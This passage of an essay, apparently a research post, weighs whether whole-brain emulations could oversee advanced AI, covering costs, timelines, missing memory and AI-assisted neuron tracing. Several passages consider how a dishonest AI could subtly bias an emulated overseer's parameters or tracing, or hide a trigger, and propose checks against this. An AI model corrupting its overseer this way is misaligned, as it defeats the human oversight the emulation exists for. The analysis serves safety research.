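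These predictions mainly concern feeding and grooming. The model's neurons don't fire until something stimulates them. Its synapses never change, so the simulated fly can respond to sugar but can't learn to avoid it.

Other teams have built virtual fly bodies that walk, fly and follow scents. Most of these bodies use controllers that are much simpler than a whole-brain model. In one case, engineers trained an artificial network to copy the movements of real flies. A lifelike video of a virtual fly is therefore weak evidence that anyone has emulated a fly's brain.

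Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that a wiring diagram alone may not be enough to emulate a brain. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but the best models still reproduce only basic behaviour such as crawling. When researchers stimulated its neurons one at a time and measured the effects on the others, signals often took different routes from those expected from the diagram. Some of the signals were chemicals that travelled outside the synapses.

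The closest thing to a human model is a simulation of 86 billion simple neurons by researchers at Fudan University in China. They extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. According to Asimov Press, the simulation also had only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses per neuron as a real brain. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics processors. At that speed, a forty-hour review would take three and a half to six and a half months.

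### What an overseer would still lack

Memory is the most serious gap. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web version of the field's main report, defines a "minimal brain emulation" as one that includes nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their synapses and a variety of cell types, and runs on the timescale of neurons' spikes. The definition doesn't mention learning, though a table in the longer version could be read as also requiring full plasticity. Under this definition, a model could qualify as an emulation and still forget the first test result in a report before it reached the last.

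Adding memory to an emulation is hard because the brain changes at several speeds. Some synapses strengthen within minutes, while branches of neurons grow and retract over days or weeks. The methods that show every synapse in a piece of brain destroy the tissue, so researchers get one picture of each brain and can't watch it learn.

| What an overseer must do | What the brain needs for it | Present state |
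|---|---|---|
| Remember yesterday's warning | Lasting changes in synapses | Most models leave them out |
| Stay alert, and worry at the right time | Hormones and other chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons | Most models leave them out, and sensors exist for only 12 to 15 of the chemicals |
| Read a plan and question it | Language, reasoning and learning working together | No model comes close, and surgeons can record only about 100 human neurons at once with the best probes |
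| Judge as one particular person would | That person's own connections | The largest human map covers less than a millionth of a brain |

The missing chemicals could matter almost as much as memory. An emulation that reasoned well but never felt uneasy might approve plans the original person would have refused.

### Estimates of cost and time

Mapping a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, is the usual test of whether mapping a human brain is affordable. In an essay for Asimov Press, Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, compares two cost estimates. The first, made in 2023 by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, assumed that people would do most of the proofreading. Schons's own estimate relies on three newer techniques: swelling the tissue so that ordinary microscopes can see synapses, labelling each neuron with a distinctive mixture of proteins, and correcting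 tracing errors with an AI system called PATHFINDER.

The 2026 post that estimated an emulation's chip requirements also worked out the cost of scanning a human brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a date, which it attributes to Sandberg and Bostrom.

| Goal | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse map, as of 2023 | $7 billion to $21 billion, and up to 17 years | Wellcome Trust |
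| Mouse map, with newer techniques | $100 million and about five years | Schons |
| Human scan with electron microscopes | About 30,000 microscopes running for a decade | Current speeds, in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Human scan with swollen tissue | About $4 billion and one year | The 2026 post, assuming a combination of techniques that nobody has yet made work |
| First human emulation | The "next few decades" | Schons's judgement |
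| First human emulation | About a 50 per cent chance by 2064 | *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* |

Schons's mouse estimate covers only the map, and it is at the bottom of the range in his own report, which puts the cost of a full mouse programme at $100 million to about $1 billion. Turning a map into a working brain also requires the rules by which neurons learn, and nobody knows how many experiments it would take to find them. The 2026 post estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

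The size of the human brain makes emulating it harder. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 7 million hours and a human brain about 18 billion hours, although many copies of PATHFINDER could work in parallel. Images of a whole human brain would fill 1 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression, depending on how much detail each point records. The world's total digital storage in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes.

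Neither date is supported by much argument. Schons based his on an informed judgement of recent breakthroughs and trends, after discussions with more than 50 researchers, rather than on a model. The 2064 estimate predates the first complete map of an adult fly's brain and depends heavily on which features of neurons turn out to be essential.

### Will advanced AI come first?

The 2026 post predicts AI with general human-level abilities within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. Even the latest date, 2046, is well before 2064. A more cautious forecaster might add several decades to the AI prediction and conclude that emulation could come first.

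I doubt that slow AI progress would help emulation as much as this suggests, because emulation depends on AI too. If AI stopped improving, people would have to do more of the proofreading, and the Wellcome Trust's figures would look more realistic than Schons's. Emulation would be more likely to come first if governments restricted general AI but let narrow tools for tracing neurons continue to improve.

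Rapid AI progress would make emulation possible sooner, but not immediately. The 2026 post estimates that even with superhuman AI, the first human emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, the chemical preparation of a brain takes weeks, and a careful team would want to emulate a mouse before destroying a person's brain. During that time, the AI would have no emulated overseer and would be doing much of the work of making one.

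### What AI already contributes

Tracing a fly neuron by hand took about eleven hours. When AI did the first pass, people spent 19 minutes proofreading each neuron. A preprint on PATHFINDER reports a further 84-fold gain on high-quality images, but other groups have yet to confirm it. People have checked only about 2 per cent of the neurons in the largest mouse map, and the rest are unchecked software output.

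AI also helps choose the parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of part of the fly's visual system, with about 45,000 neurons, whose builders trained it to detect movement in film clips. Training set the connection strengths and how fast each type of neuron responds. The trained model reproduced several known properties of real fly neurons.

Many sets of parameters can produce the same brain activity, which would make it easier for a dishonest AI to choose a set that matches the recordings but makes the overseer slightly more trusting. Researchers can narrow the options by stimulating individual neurons and measuring the results, but they can't do this across a living human brain.

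In some cases AI replaces measurement altogether. One team trained a network to predict where certain proteins lie at synapses from the shape of the tissue alone, which saves rounds of staining. If builders used this on a human brain, some of the overseer's parameters would be an AI's predictions. They should still stain a random sample of the tissue and compare the results with those predictions.

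The 2025 report states that its team used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to search the literature, extract data from papers and draft some sections, and that the team checked all of this work. This matters because a field this small relies on a few reference works, and an error in one of them could affect many projects.

### Who would build one

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, mostly in university laboratories. They argue that start-ups and focused research organisations (non-profits set up to finish one large project) may suit the work better. Public funding is uncertain. A Harvard-led project to map part of a mouse brain, with $33 million from the US government, seems to have lost support when funding priorities changed in early 2025.

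Some of the experts have a stake in the outcome. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Shiu holds equity in Eon Systems, a brain-emulation company, and Schons owns the company that coordinated the report.

Scanning a human brain would need facilities the size of a semiconductor factory, so there may be only one or two builders. A single site would be easier to guard than twenty, but nobody else could repeat the work independently, which is one of the better ways to detect a change made by an untrustworthy tool. Google Research, which made the neuron-tracing software PATHFINDER, is part of a company that develops frontier AI. An overseer for Google's models should probably have its neurons traced again with another organization's software.

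### Is emulation worth pursuing for safety?

According to the 2026 post, the safety case is weak. Emulations would arrive late and be expensive, with a central estimate of 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $40,000 an hour.

They would also be slower than the overseer in the training run. The chips have to synchronize after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. At twenty times human speed, each step would have to finish in five microseconds, but the arithmetic for the neurons alone takes about eleven. The post puts the practical limit at around five times human speed. A forty-hour review would then take eight hours instead of two and cost $320,000, compared with about $8,000 for a well-paid human expert.

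The post also questions whether an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. Researchers can already examine the internals of language models and test them at length, whereas an emulation with faulty learning rules might behave as if drugged.

On this view, emulation matters only if governments pause the development of advanced AI and hold the pause until emulations are ready. Suppose the pause has a constant monthly risk h of collapsing, emulations arrive after T months, and without early funding they would have arrived Δ months later. The funding makes a difference only if the pause collapses between those two dates, which has a probability of

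e^(−hT) · (1 − e^(−hΔ))

For a small Δ, this chance is greatest when h is about 1/T. The post assumes that emulations take twelve months and that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months, so the chance is at most 0.9 per cent. This result depends mostly on the estimate of time saved. If early work saved three months, the chance would be about 8 per cent. The post's reason for the low estimate is that advanced AI would quickly redo most of what people had achieved.

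Other critics think emulation research is harmful unless it succeeds completely, because partial emulations would help AI developers first. They also object to filling gaps in the data with machine learning, because it is easier to train a system to be capable than to make it capable in the way a particular human is. The result might behave like the person for half a minute, then become steadily less human as its artificial learning rules took effect. Using it as an overseer would be worse than having none, because people would trust it.

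The two groups of critics disagree about how much emulation research speeds up AI. The 2026 post estimates that $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, since neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress. Those who fear partial emulations agree that little has transferred so far, but they say this is because neuroscientists don't yet understand the brain well enough, and that a project close to success would have more to offer. They also concede that mapping the brain's connections without working out how neurons learn might be safe or even helpful. But an overseer needs to learn, so the map alone wouldn't be enough to build one.

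Schons now thinks medicine and basic science may be stronger reasons than safety to pursue emulation. Emulations could let researchers try some experiments on a computer first, including ones relevant to mental illness. If people pay for the technology for its medical and scientific uses, an emulated overseer would be a by-product, and its cost would not have to include the full cost of developing emulation.

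The cost comparison also treats an overseer as ordinary labour. An emulation would complete fifty reviews in about 17 days of computing, at $320,000 each or $16 million in total. One human expert would charge about $400,000 for the same reviews but need fifty working weeks. A company under no time pressure should choose the human, but one that would otherwise skip the reviews to keep up with its competitors might find the emulation worth the money, if the emulation could be trusted.

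The 2026 post's calculation omits another benefit of early work. Today's fly maps and recordings were made before any AI had a reason to corrupt an overseer. If people keep protected copies, they can require any future simulator to reproduce those results. The test wouldn't reveal a rare hidden trigger, but it would provide one check designed without the supervised AI's involvement.
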